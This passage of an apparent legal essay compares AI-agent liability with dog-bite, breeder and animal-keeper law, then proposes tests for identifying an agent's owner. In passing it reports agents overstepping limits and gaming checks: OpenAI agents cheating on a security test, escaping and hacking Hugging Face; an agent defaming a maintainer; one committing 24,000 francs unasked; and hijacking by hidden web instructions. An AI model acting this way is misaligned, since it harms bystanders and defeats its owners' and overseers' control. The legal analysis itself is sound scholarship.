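An Indiana appeal court applied that rule a century later in *Brown v. Southside Animal Shelter* (2020), available from the Animal Legal & Historical Center. Grieg, a Gordon Setter, had bitten a two-year-old boy in one home and lunged at a man in another. Southside accepted him in December 2015. Its staff had heard about the lunge and asked the previous shelter for its assessment of his behaviour. They let Mark Brown adopt Grieg on New Year's Eve, before the assessment arrived, and didn't mention the lunge. Brown signed a release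 stating that the dog's history was unknown. At about 1 a.m. the next day, Grieg attacked Brown's six-year-old daughter, Brooke, and permanently scarred her face.

The trial judge had dismissed the family's claim, but the appeal court revived it, holding that Southside had a duty to disclose any viciousness it knew about or could reasonably have discovered. The court reaffirmed its decision on rehearing, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *On rehearing, appellate court reaffirms ruling against animal shelter*. It left for trial whether Southside had breached that duty and whether any breach caused Brooke's injuries.

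Causation defeated a similar claim in New York. A woman adopted a dog named Lucky from the North Shore Animal League, and he bit her in the face. According to Pospis Law's *Dog Bite Case Against North Shore Animal League Survives Summary Judgment* (2014), she complained that the shelter had not told her that two earlier adopters had returned him, one because he had bitten a child. The trial judge let most of her claims proceed, but an appeal court reversed in 2016. In a passage quoted in Pospis Law's *Dog Bite Case Dismissed; Plaintiff Was Aware of Adopted Dog’s Vicious Propensities* (2016), the judges explained that a warning is required so that the new keeper can take precautions. This adopter had already had ample opportunity to see Lucky's aggression for herself, so the shelter's failure to warn her was not the legal cause of her injury.

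A seller's risk of liability therefore falls as the new keeper gets to know the animal. The seller may also be liable only to the first recipient. In a 2004 New York case summarised by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, a man gave away a Rottweiler, allegedly without disclosing that he knew it was vicious. The recipient passed the dog to his father, and it bit the father the next day. The court held that the original giver owed the father no duty to warn, even though the father alleged that the giver knew where the dog was going. On that reasoning, a passer-by would find it even harder to sue the seller directly.

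### Statutes on bite history

Two states have gone further by statute. Virginia requires shelters, animal control officers and certain other officials to ask whether a dog or cat they take in has bitten a person or another animal, and to record the answer. They must disclose any bite they know of, with its date and circumstances, when they release the animal for adoption, return it to its owner or transfer it to another agency. Failure to do so is a minor criminal offence under the Code of Virginia's *Disclosure of animal bite history; penalties* (2018). The duty to ask is valuable because a shelter that never asked would have nothing to disclose.

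California followed with *Assembly Bill No. 588* (2019). The law firm CaseyGerry explains that a shelter or rescue group must disclose in writing any bite it knows of that broke a person's skin, if the dog was over four months old. It must also get the adopter's signed acknowledgment.

Neither statute is aimed at breeders. California has a separate law on dog breeders, the *Polanco-Lockyer Pet Breeder Warranty Act* (Animal Legal & Historical Center). The disclosures it requires include known disease, veterinary records and basic facts about the dog, but not its temperament. Someone harmed because a breeder didn't disclose a previous bite would have to rely mainly on the common law.

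In February 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded more than $5.4 million to a woman named Horta, whom a dog called Maximus had attacked at a city shelter. She alleged that nobody had properly warned her about his earlier bites, which had sent two people to hospital, although the shelter's own records carried the warning "USE EXTREME CAUTION!!!" The jurors put 62.5% of the responsibility on the city, 25% on a rescue group and 12.5% on Horta, according to WCBM's *Jury awards $5.4 million after dog with bite history attacks woman*. Her share comes to about $675,000. The city's percentage is a poor guide to what a breeder might owe, because she also sued the city for failing to control the dog.

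The city had already paid $3.25 million to settle with another woman, Kristin Wright, who said its staff had not told her that the pit bull she adopted had bitten before. ArcaMax reports that the settlement led the city to adopt a formal disclosure policy in November 2025.

### Broken promises to the buyer

A buyer can also sue for breach of a warranty, which is a promise about the goods that the seller made or that the law implies. These claims seldom succeed after a bite. The *Whitmer* court refused to infer a promise that a dog would never bite, since even docile dogs sometimes do. It also held that a description of the dog's character applied only at the time of sale. The *Blaha* court adopted both points and decided that the Stuards had promised only a good retriever.

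The South Dakota court accepted that a seller can create a warranty by answering a direct question. A seller who answers that a dog has never bitten anyone, knowing that it has, would therefore likely face a much greater risk of liability than the Stuards did. South Dakota also extends warranties to anyone who might reasonably be expected to be affected by the goods, which could help a victim who bought nothing.

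### Whether a living animal is a product

If an animal counts as a product, its seller can be strictly liable for a defect even if the seller hid nothing. American courts disagree about whether animals are products. A New York court held in 1977 that a diseased hamster was one, because a breeder or shop selling sick animals should be no less accountable than a business selling defective manufactured goods. Courts in Oregon and Connecticut also treated a rabid skunk and a puppy with parasites as products. Courts in Illinois, Missouri and South Dakota have held that living creatures cannot be products because they keep changing after the sale.

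The California Court of Appeal reviewed these decisions in *Pankey v. Petco Animal Supplies* (2020). Ten-year-old Aidan Pankey had died of rat bite fever, which he caught from a pet-shop rat. A jury rejected his father's claims of negligence and strict liability. On appeal, the father argued that the jury should have been allowed to consider whether the rat was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. The court disagreed, holding that an unaltered pet is not a product in a design-defect claim, partly because nobody designed it. It also noted that the bacteria do not make rats ill, so this rat was not diseased. A dissenting judge thought that an animal on sale in a pet shop plainly fitted the usual definition of a product.

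The disagreement matters less for bites, because the animals that courts in New York, Oregon and Connecticut treated as products carried disease. Courts refused to treat the animal as a product in the temperament cases that the California judges cited, including *Blaha* and one about a horse that bit and kicked. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a newer edition of the influential summary of American law, likewise addresses animals sold "in a diseased condition".

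Parent argues in *Every Dog Can Have Its Day* that every state should treat pets as products, because poor breeding and training and careless sales have led to horrific injuries. A compromise, which the *Pankey* court discussed and rejected, would count the animal as a product but require the victim to prove that it had not changed substantially since the sale. That seems more sensible than a blanket exclusion. It would have defeated the Schnebles' claim after two and a half years, but could still allow a claim about a dog that attacks on its first night in a new home. However, victims would often find it difficult to prove that an animal's temperament was already fixed at the sale.

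### What the victim did

Provocation can defeat a claim outright. Illinois makes owners liable only for attacks "without provocation", according to the Illinois Courts' jury-instruction notes. Provocation is judged by how a normal, or "reasonable", dog would react, according to LSU Law Center's *The Reasonable Dog Standard for Dog Bite Cases*, a brief on a claim by a woman bitten by her neighbour's dog. This standard should prevent the owner of an unusually touchy dog from treating an ordinary pat on the head as provocation.

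In England, section 5 of the *Animals Act 1971* removes strict liability in three situations:

- The damage is wholly the victim's own fault.
- The victim voluntarily accepted the risk. This defence does not apply to somebody employed by a keeper who runs a risk incidental to the job.
- The victim was trespassing where the animal was kept, and the animal was not there to protect people or property, or it was reasonable to keep it there for that purpose.

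A trespasser whose claim under the Act fails might still sue in negligence, because the exception covers only strict liability. Where the victim was partly at fault, section 10 lets a court reduce the award instead of refusing it. A visitor who ignores a warning sign may get nothing if the judge decides they accepted the risk, but most of their damages if the judge decides they were only careless.

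California law makes it harder for people who handle animals for a living to sue owners over their injuries. In *Priebe v. Nelson* (2006), a Staffordshire terrier had mauled a kennel worker, Marta Priebe, on a walk. The California Supreme Court held that she could not use the state's dog-bite statute, because being bitten is an inherent risk of kennel work. But she could still sue under the common law if the owner knew, or had reason to know, that the dog was vicious and had not told her. The dog had bitten his owner a year earlier, and the two sides disputed what the owner had told the kennel.

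Vanessa Garretson, a dog groomer, lost her entire case over a bite from a Husky named Tahoe. When she asked the man who brought Tahoe in about any behavioural problems, he replied that Tahoe "did not like his feet being messed with". Tahoe bit her wrist as she was clipping the nails on his fourth paw. In *Garretson v. Murrillo* (2025), the California Court of Appeal held that the man's remark did not show that the owner knew Tahoe was aggressive. The result seems harsh, since the man had mentioned what provoked the dog. But a fuller warning would not have helped her either, because she would then have accepted a known risk. The decision is unpublished, so Californian lawyers generally cannot cite it as authority.

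The courts reason that handlers are paid for the work and are usually the only people who can take precautions while they have the dog. This reasoning does not apply while the owner still has control. In *Prays v. Perryman*, a groomer had not accepted the risk because the owner was holding the dog on a leash when it bit the groomer, according to *Dogs*, the Animal Legal & Historical Center's list of case summaries. English law protects employees more. On the wording of the 1971 Act, a kennel worker in Priebe's position would not have accepted the risk voluntarily, because her employer had possession of the dog and was therefore a keeper.

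### Dividing a $50,000 bite

Suppose a dog bites a visitor, causing a $50,000 loss, in a state that makes owners strictly liable for bites and divides losses by percentage. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

| Assumption | Keeper | Seller | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller hid an earlier bite, and the keeper had no chance to discover the danger | 60%: $30,000 | 40%: $20,000 | Nothing |
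| The seller was honest, but the victim provoked the dog | 70%: $35,000 | Nothing | 30%: $15,000 |
| The seller was honest and the victim did nothing wrong | 100%: $50,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

Local rules could change these figures. If the keeper had already seen the dog snap at people, then under the reasoning in Lucky's case, the keeper would also bear the seller's $20,000. A court that followed the Rottweiler decision might not let the visitor sue the seller. The keeper would then have to pay everything and try to recover the $20,000 from the seller. In Illinois, the victim would bear the full $50,000 if the dog had been provoked.

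Even so, in an ordinary bite case the keeper bears most of the loss, because the keeper, not the breeder, controls the animal every day. A breeder cannot retrain or restrain a dog after selling it, but a developer may be able to change an agent long after its owner starts using it.

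## Whether an AI agent is enough like an animal for the rules to carry over

Lawyers and engineers were comparing robots and driverless cars with animals long before personal AI agents existed. Several differences between animals and AI agents could stop animal law from carrying over, including the control that many developers keep over their agents.

### How the comparison developed

In *Frankenstein unbound*, a paper mainly about crimes by humanoid machines, Lehman-Wilzig (1981) sorted harmful AI behaviour into four categories and examined existing legal categories that lawmakers might build on. In 2009 Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed "robots as animals" as a framework for deciding liability for accidents with robots. A follow-up paper a year later emphasized whether a robot was dangerous or safe, and suggested that bans or restrictions like those on dangerous dogs might suit dangerous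 robots.

In *Sit, Stay, Drive*, Duffy and Hopkins (2013) compared driverless cars to dogs, reasoning that dogs and computers are both property and can both act independently of their owners. They concluded that owners of driverless cars should be strictly liable, which they thought would be fair without discouraging people from adopting the cars. That conclusion fits the American dog-bite statutes, but at common law the owner of a dog not known to be dangerous isn't strictly liable. Anyone who compares a machine to a dog therefore has to specify which dog law they mean.

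In *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio accepted that robots resemble animals in being useful, alien and easy to grow fond of, but considered the comparison misleading about both liability and moral status. In a 2019 post on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher found only some of their criticisms valid. An owner's fondness for a machine has no bearing on who should compensate a stranger it harms, so for liability the comparison has to rest on other similarities.

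### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain and the AI scientist Joshua Joseph, all of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, have developed a "canine agentic framework" for AI agents. It grades a system on how dangerous it is and how "domesticated" it is, meaning how closely it is attached to a responsible person who can control it. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, traces the idea to medieval English law, which regulated dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated foxes and had wolves killed.

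| Class | Danger | Responsible person | Example in Harvard Gazette | Example in Farrar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | Air Canada's chatbot | New York City's chatbot for businesses, which told owners they could take a cut of workers' tips |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | Military AI | AI that prioritises emergency patients or drives a car |
| Fox | Low | No | The agent that attacked a software maintainer | An open-source model that thousands of developers copy and modify |
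| Wolf | High | No | An agent with no clear owner that empties a crypto wallet | Agents that earn money and create further agents |

Domestication combines whether somebody controls the agent with whether a victim can hold somebody responsible, and the two don't always go together. MJ Rathbun, the fox in the table, had an owner who could stop it but stayed anonymous. Farrar illustrates the wolf with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had lost control of them, but Hugging Face could easily have worked out whom to sue.

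Under the common law, someone who keeps a captive wolf is strictly liable for harm it causes, but the wolf in Weinstock's framework has no keeper. A judge who equated the two would look for a strictly liable keeper in cases where the framework assumes there is none.

Weinstock also describes agents that keep running with nothing left to do after somebody set them a task and forgot them. In the Harvard Gazette, he compares them to stray dogs. The Animals Act's rule on lost animals would work well here. It would keep an owner responsible for a forgotten agent until they shut it down or somebody else took it over, which seems fair because switching off an agent is usually easier than catching a dog. Weinstock expects harder cases in which agents direct other agents through thousands of layers, until nobody can connect the harm to the person who started the chain.

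For agents that do have owners, the four classes don't settle whether a victim must prove carelessness. The framework is more useful for judging what makes an agent dangerous. Weinstock considers an agent much more dangerous once it has access to money, so an owner can turn a low-risk agent into a high-risk one in a minute by connecting a bank account, whereas no owner can change a dog that quickly. A liability rule for agents should therefore depend on the permissions an owner has granted as well as on the software.

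### A proposal to adapt the Animals Act

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) compares releasing an agent to letting a wild animal loose, and suggests adapting the Animals Act 1971 into a new law on AI agents. The paper is mainly about crime, but a legislature could use the same scheme for compensation.

The user would be the agent's keeper. A court would ask whether the agent belonged to a "dangerous species", which might mean an agent with known criminal features, one without safeguards, or an open-source model that nobody had tested by deliberately attacking it. A user who knew of the danger and lost control of the agent would be liable for the resulting harm, even without proof of intent or carelessness.

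Krook doubts this would always work. An agent may never have done anything dangerous before, and if its misbehaviour is "random and sporadic", the user could hardly know it was dangerous. The user would then escape liability, and the supposedly strict rule would again depend on foreseeability.

This worry applies to only one of the Act's two rules. Only the rule for ordinary species, which covers dogs, requires knowledge. Krook merges the two rules by making knowledge part of the test for a dangerous species and giving the example of a dog known to have attacked people. A legislature could put agents without safeguards in the dangerous class and so make their owners liable for sporadic misbehaviour too, if it was willing to hold some owners liable for behaviour they had no way of knowing about.

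More owners might be liable than Krook expects, even under the rule for ordinary species. In *Mirvahedy*, the Henleys were liable because they knew how horses in general behave when terrified. By the same reasoning, an owner who knows that agents sometimes take extreme measures when something blocks their task might be liable even if their own agent had never done so.

The harder problem is defining the dangerous class. For animals, Parliament relied partly on whether people in Britain commonly domesticate the species, and there is no such custom for software. Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) objects that developers train every AI system to serve people, so all of them are domesticated in a sense, yet nobody understands their decisions well enough to pick out the safe ones. Krook's criteria of safeguards and testing would be more workable, but a list based on them could be out of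 date within months. MJ Rathbun's owner kept switching between models from different companies, so that agent could have moved in and out of the dangerous class from day to day.

### What agents and animals share

Animals and agents can both do harm that nobody chose, and neither can pay for it. Lior rejects the animal comparison overall but considers this resemblance clear, and adds that neither can fully communicate with people. That last point is weaker now, because today's agents can explain themselves at length, though not always truthfully. The resemblance supports holding some person responsible for the harm, even if that person never intended it.

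Animals and AI agents also both serve somebody. Chris Boyd wanted a morning news digest from his agent, but it spammed strangers, who got no benefit from the agent. It seems fairer for the person who benefits from an agent to bear the loss than for a bystander to.

Under German law, the keeper of an animal that serves their livelihood can avoid liability by proving reasonable care, but a pet owner cannot. A legislature that copied this rule for AI agents would have to decide which agents count as working animals. A freelancer whose agent sends invoices could claim the exception and try to prove reasonable care. MJ Rathbun's owner, who was running "a kind of social experiment", would be treated like a pet owner.

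Owners can restrain agents, as they can animals. They can withhold passwords, require the agent to ask before it pays or publishes, or switch it off. Constant supervision is less realistic. Krook points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions, and reviewing each one would make the work very slow. It also matters whom a restraint protects. A farmer who fenced his livestock out of his own vegetable garden but left the gate to the road open would get little sympathy from a court. MJ Rathbun ran on an isolated machine, which protected its owner's data but not the people it wrote about.

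### Where the comparison fails

Courts excuse breeders largely because the buyer controls the dog after the sale. A company that hosts an agent, or supplies its model over the internet, can still change every customer's agent. Omri Rachum-Twaig's *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020) proposes duties with no parallel in the law on breeders, including monitoring, built-in emergency brakes, and continuing support and patches. Anyone who failed to meet them would be presumed negligent. A developer who can still change an agent should therefore not get a breeder's near-immunity. The comparison with breeders fits better when the owner runs a downloaded model at home, because the developer can no longer alter that copy.

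Updates also make an agent's past behaviour less informative. A dog that has been gentle for six years will probably be gentle tomorrow, but an agent may behave differently after an update. So owners shouldn't be able to rely on a clean record from an earlier version, and a fault in that version shouldn't count against them once the developer has fixed it.

For the known-propensity rule, the most important difference between agents and animals is that many owners run copies of the same agent. As an invented example, suppose an agent does something harmful once in every 10,000 tasks and its owner gives it ten tasks a day. The owner has about a 69% chance of seeing no failure in the first year. But if 100,000 people use the agent this way, there will be about 100 failures a day. Misbehaviour that looks random to one owner may therefore be obvious to a developer who collects reports, and soon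 to the public.

A court then has to decide whether, once one copy's failure has been published, every other owner counts as knowing of a dangerous propensity. In *Bard*, New York's highest court refused to infer that a particular bull was vicious from the dangers of breeding bulls in general, whereas the English judges in *Mirvahedy* relied on what horses in general do. The English approach suits agents better, because two copies of a model are far more alike than two bulls. But without limits it would make every owner liable for any harm their agent caused, since it is widely known that AI agents sometimes go wrong.

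It would be sensible to treat owners as knowing about a published failure only if their own agent was materially the same as the one that failed, meaning the same model and version with similar instructions and permissions. Two OpenClaw agents with different personality files may behave quite differently. The harm should also be of the same kind, since liability at common law depends on knowledge of the particular danger that caused the injury. An owner who reads that an agent deleted its owner's inbox has not learned that it might defame a stranger. Finally, the failure must be one that the owner had heard about or that a reasonably attentive owner would have. A warning displayed in the program should be enough, but a post on a developers' forum should not.

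Copies also make it harder to deal with a dangerous agent. A court can have a vicious dog destroyed, but an owner can replace a deleted agent with an identical one. Krook rejects punishing AI systems themselves for a similar reason. A user can get round a penalty on one copy by opening a new chat, while a penalty on the whole model also affects copies that caused no harm. Correcting a fault that all the copies share would protect more people, and often only the developer can do that.

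Agents also follow instructions that a dog could not understand, so an owner's words matter much more than they do in a dog case. A court can read what the owner told the agent, and a reckless instruction is evidence of fault that victims of animals rarely have. But agents can also cause harm by taking a lawful instruction too far. Krook imagines a user who asks an agent to "make me lots of money" and finds that it has set up a pyramid scheme. South Africa's test, whether an animal acted contrary to the nature of its kind, would be hard to apply here, because the agent was doing what its developer built it to do.

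Some lawyers would go further and have agents follow the law as well as their owners' instructions. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues observe in *Law-Following AI* that the law protects animals only by imposing duties on humans. According to Krook, they argue that the law should require AI agents to comply with it because agents can "understand" it. If agents came with that ability, an owner could reasonably expect one to refuse an illegal shortcut without being told, and a failure to refuse would suggest that the developer was at fault.

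AI agents often cause different kinds of harm than animals do. The German and Californian animal statutes cover only physical harm, so neither would help Scott Shambaugh, whose reputation was harmed, even if a legislature replaced "animal" with "AI agent" throughout. A new statute would have to list financial and reputational losses expressly. It might also need to limit liability for them, since one agent can send false messages to thousands of people in an afternoon.

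Physical harm is possible too. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where agents can hire people for errands. One agent looked for someone to meet its owner outside a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. An agent could in principle hire someone for a task that injures a third person, and a statute limited to financial harm would not cover that injury.

The kennel in *Whitmer* had no duty to warn its buyers because ordinary people know how dogs behave. Few owners know as much about AI agents, so developers should have to warn them of dangers that would be obvious in an animal. This gap may narrow, and Krook expects negligence claims against users to become easier as the risks become common knowledge.

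Victims also have less chance to avoid an agent than a dog. A postal carrier can stay outside the gate when a dog snarls, but someone who receives an email may not know that an agent wrote it. Courts should therefore be reluctant to find that a victim provoked an agent or accepted the risk. Closing a pull request, as Shambaugh did, is an ordinary part of a maintainer's work and shouldn't count as provocation.

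### Comparing agents with employees

Lior would treat an AI agent as an employee and apply *respondeat superior*, the American name for an employer's vicarious liability. Whoever was best able to supervise and direct the agent at the time would be liable. Lior expects this to be the developer more often while a technology is new, and the owner or operator more often as its use spreads. If several people shared control, each would be liable to the victim for the whole loss.

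One of Lior's examples is a security robot that runs over an infant while patrolling a shopping mall's car park. The mall would be liable because it chose the route and could monitor the robot. If the designer already knew of the malfunction and had not updated the software, the designer would share the liability, because the mall could not have made that repair.

Comparing agents to employees takes account of the job an owner gives an agent, which has no real counterpart in the law on pets. Employers often worry that staff will put their own interests first, but Lior thinks the danger with AI is "excessive loyalty", where a system takes extreme measures to complete its task. That describes MJ Rathbun better than any comparison with a dog bite, since the agent attacked Shambaugh after he rejected the code it was supposed to get accepted. Liability also encourages employers to select, train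 and monitor their staff, and owners can do some of this with agents.

Comparing AI agents to employees could be harsher on owners than employment law is on employers. An employer can argue that an employee was off duty, but Lior considers an AI system to be on duty from the moment it is switched on. The comparison also conflicts with existing law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has rejected vicarious liability for AI, and the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of American law, excludes computer programs and treats them as instruments of the people who use them. Lior answers that the Restatement described programs "at present" and that the technology has since changed.

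Lior concedes that "there is something inherently false about this analogy" and values it mainly because it leads to strict liability. A more recent paper, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), applies principal-agent theory to systems built on large language models, the kind of AI behind today's agents.

### Comparing agents with products

Product law deals well with a fault that many copies share. A design defect is present in every unit, so evidence from one accident can help the next victim, and the law directs the claim at the company that made the design. Animal rules are a poor fit for shared faults because a dog's dangerous tendency is usually particular to that dog.

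Lior sees two obstacles to relying on product law. American law usually requires a victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is difficult when nobody can fully explain why the system did what it did. And a developer can easily meet its duty to warn by attaching a long list of possible dangers. Product law is also of little use when an agent works as designed and the harm comes from an owner who gave it belligerent instructions and access to a public blog.

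Under two other proposals, the right comparison depends on the case. *Acting with AI* (2026) sorts cases by how the person and the AI interacted. If the person used the AI only as a tool, the ordinary rules on product defects and warnings apply. If the person and the AI planned the task together, a court would use the test for independent contractors, which depends on how much control the person had. The paper puts "autonomous drift" in a separate category, which seems to describe MJ Rathbun best if its owner's account is true.

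Ignacio Cofone places AI systems on a scale that runs from tools through wild and domestic animals to children and adults. According to The Regulatory Review's *Robots Are People Too…Maybe* (2019), Cofone would make Microsoft's liability for its chatbot Tay depend on how far the company could have foreseen what Tay did. Lior objects that people can adjust the scale to reach whichever comparison they already prefer. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to a lawyer who chooses the employee comparison because it produces strict liability.

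A legislature can borrow from animal, employment and product law without deciding whether an agent is most like an animal, an employee or a product. Judges have less freedom. The Animals Act covers only animals, so an English judge could not apply it to software without new legislation. An American court could extend the known-propensity rule to agents, because judges made that rule. The victim would still have to show what the owner knew, or should have known, about that version of the agent.

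## Deciding who counts as the owner, and finding that person

A rule that makes owners pay doesn't help a victim who cannot identify the owner. This can be harder with an AI agent than with a dog, which usually lives at somebody's house. One person may set the agent's task, another may pay the subscription, and a company may run the computer. The victim may also know the agent only by an invented name.

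### A test for ownership

No court or legislature appears to have adopted a test for who owns a personal AI agent. French courts decide who has custody of an animal by looking for the person with the powers to direct, control and use it, and that approach adapts fairly well to software. A court could ask five questions:

- Who set the goal? The agent's message history and configuration files will often show this.
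- Who granted access? Somebody connected the email account, bank card or website login that the agent used to cause the harm.
- Who can stop the agent? This means a practical power to switch off this particular agent or withdraw its permissions.
- Who benefits from its work?
- Who pays for it? Billing records are easy to obtain, but they show only whose card the company charged.

Who set the agent's goal and who gave it access should count most, because an agent needs both to act. Someone who did both is the owner. If different people did these things, the owner is whichever of them could have stopped the agent, and if both could, both are owners. Evidence of who benefited from the agent or paid for it can support a finding when other evidence is weak, but neither should be enough alone, since a person who pays the bill may not know what the agent is doing.

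An owner can set an agent's goal without approving every step it takes. *Acting with AI* recounts how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Under the paper's independent-contractor test, he would generally not be liable for how the agent went about the job. Under the paper's approach, a user would also have no responsibility when an agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. Both rules concern when an owner should be liable, and on the five questions, Heyneman owned the agent throughout. Courts should decide ownership separately from liability, or an owner who gives vague instructions could deny that the agent was theirs.

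### Agents at home and agents run by companies

When somebody runs an agent on their own computer, the owner is normally the person who installed it, gave it a task and connected its accounts. The anonymous person who ran the agent MJ Rathbun plainly qualifies. The company supplying the AI model is not an owner, because although it can cut off service, it did not choose the task or hand over the logins. A company that only rents out the server is not an owner either.

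The test is less clear when one person sets up an agent for another. Suppose a man installs an agent for his grandmother, connects her email and keeps the administrator password, and she tells the agent what to do. He granted the access, she sets the goals and either of them can switch it off, so both are owners. That seems harsh for a relative who was trying to help, but he could end his share of the responsibility by giving her the password and showing her how to use it.

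When a company hosts an agent, the customer is still the owner if they chose the task and connected the accounts. The company can also stop the agent and earns money from it, but those facts bear on its liability as developer. If the company sets the goal, as when a shopping agent steers purchases towards advertisers, the company should answer for the resulting harm. Ownership is harder to decide when the company switched a feature on by default. The customer may have accepted terms that let the feature read their messages without ever giving it a task, and a court should hesitate to treat that acceptance as granting access.

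### Family accounts and children

A parent often pays for an account that a teenager uses. If the teenager set the task and connected their own messaging accounts, the teenager is the owner under the test, and a teenager can rarely pay damages. The Animals Act treats the head of the household as a keeper when a child under sixteen owns or possesses the animal, and a statute on agents could copy that rule. Without such a rule, a victim would probably have to show that the parent supervised the child carelessly, because the common law does not make parents automatically liable for their children's wrongs.

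A seventeen-year-old on a parent's subscription falls outside the Animals Act rule, though the parent may still be able to stop the agent. When a couple shares a login, the person who gave the harmful task should be the owner for that task, but the records may show only which account was used. It would be reasonable to presume that the account holder gave the instruction unless they prove otherwise.

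### Agents left running

Under the ownership test, someone who forgets about an agent still owns it, which matches the Animals Act's rule on lost animals. The owner gave the agent its goal and its access, and losing interest doesn't change that. Someone who loses the password should also remain the owner. Otherwise, owners could escape responsibility by losing control of their agents, which is when strangers most need somebody to be responsible.

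Ownership is harder to assign after a death or resale. If an owner dies while an agent is still sending messages, the estate is the natural defendant, but a relative who inherits the laptop may not know that the agent exists. That relative should become an owner only after discovering the agent and leaving it on. The same goes for someone who buys a used computer.

A company can often stop a forgotten agent sooner than its owner can. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) imagine an agent that malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Because the agent gives each website the same identifier, the websites can report it to the company running it, which can shut it down and tell the user. Chan and colleagues see this as a backup for careless users who have many agents running in the background, but they concede that companies might ignore the reports. A company that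 ignores them should be liable for its failure to act, but the user should still count as the agent's owner.

Some people would let agents exist without a human owner. President Milei of Argentina has proposed letting AI agents own and manage companies and bear responsibility for them, according to Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026). The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody can hold an agent accountable when it has no money to lose and no body to imprison. Giving the agent a company would answer the objection about money only if somebody funded the company well enough. Until then, whoever launches the agent should count as its owner.

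### Agents that create or hire other agents

If an agent creates helpers to divide up a task, their goals and permissions come from the person who started it, so that person owns them all. The number of helpers should not matter. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and more than 1,200 used an unauthorised message board to coordinate it. Naming a defendant did not require establishing what each of the 700 did.

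*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the first question after an accident is "Which AI Did It?", which is hard to answer because AIs can copy, split and merge. For an owner's liability, it is usually enough to know who started the group of agents. Identifying the specific AI matters more when agents belonging to different people work together.

Suppose Ana's agent hires Ben's agent to find customers for her, and Ben's agent sends defamatory messages about a competitor. Ana set the goal, while Ben gave his agent its access and could have switched it off. Ben therefore counts as an owner of the agent that did the harm. Ana also counts as one only if she could have cancelled the job, and she may never have known that her agent had hired another. The test gives no satisfying answer here, and a longer chain of agents would make the problem worse. Ellen Goodman, a law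 professor at Rutgers, cites research finding that when agents interact, nobody can trace bad outcomes to the agents responsible (Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*).

### When an outsider hijacks the agent

A hijacked agent is one that an outsider has made to act against its owner's wishes, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that this is possible because agents' language models sometimes fail to distinguish the user's instructions from other text they read.

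One view is that the owner should compensate the victim and then recover the money from whoever hijacked the agent. The owner, unlike the victim, chose to expose the agent to outsiders and decided how much it could do if one of them misled it. Animal law supports this view. Van Meyeren had to pay even on the assumption that an intruder had released his dogs, and article 1243 of the French code covers animals that have escaped. But the owner is seldom better placed than the victim to find an anonymous hijacker, so the owner would usually bear the loss.

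The opposing view is that the intruder's act ends the owner's responsibility. Van Meyeren's supposed intruder only opened a gate, whereas a hijacker can choose both the harm and the victim. Hijacking an agent is therefore closer to stealing a car and running somebody over. In *Franck* (1941), France's highest court held that a car's owner lost custody of it when a thief drove it away, because the owner no longer had its use, direction or control. In negligence, too, a stranger's deliberate wrongdoing usually relieves the defendant of liability, unless the defendant should have guarded against it. Holding amateur owners liable for attacks that no amateur could have prevented would also do little to prevent future attacks.

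The comparison with a stolen car fits only some hijackings. A car thief takes the car away from its owner, but a hijacker often slips in an instruction while the owner keeps every password. Under the ownership test, the intruder has set the goal, but the owner granted the access and can still stop the agent, so the owner should be liable to the victim. If the intruder has changed the passwords and locked the owner out, the owner should no longer be responsible, except for any carelessness that let the intruder in. This distinction is least convincing when an attack is over in seconds, since being able to stop the agent is little use to an owner who is asleep. The better reason for holding that owner liable is that they gave the agent the access the intruder used.

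Owners who blame a hijacker should have to prove it. A hijacker is easy to invent, and an owner who runs their own agent also controls its records. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest that an auditor might certify that an agent had been hijacked. *Acting with AI* would let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging if the logs are missing.

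### Collars, licences and microchips

The law connects a dog to a person in three ways. In England, a dog in a public place must wear a collar showing its owner's name and address, which anyone can read. Since 2016, keepers there have also had to microchip their dogs. The chip carries a number that a database matches to the keeper's details. A licence puts the owner on a public authority's list. Many American cities and counties require one, but Great Britain abolished its dog licence in the late 1980s.

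An agent could likewise display its owner's name in every message, carry a number that a court could match to a name, or appear on a government register. The number, which works like a dog's microchip, is the best model because somebody with a genuine claim can learn who the owner is without everyone else finding out. But an identifier is much easier to remove from software than a microchip is from a dog. Chan and colleagues point out that people can strip identifying data from content and may be able to remove digital watermarks.

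### Research on agent identifiers

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes unique identifiers that would link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) describes how the companies that run agents could attach them. Each running copy of an agent would have its own identifier, linked to those of any agents that created it or that it created. In one scenario, a user's agent sets up helper agents through several companies to make scam calls. The telephone company records each helper's identifier, and investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The paper recommends only limited experiments, and would still let agents without identifiers use online services.

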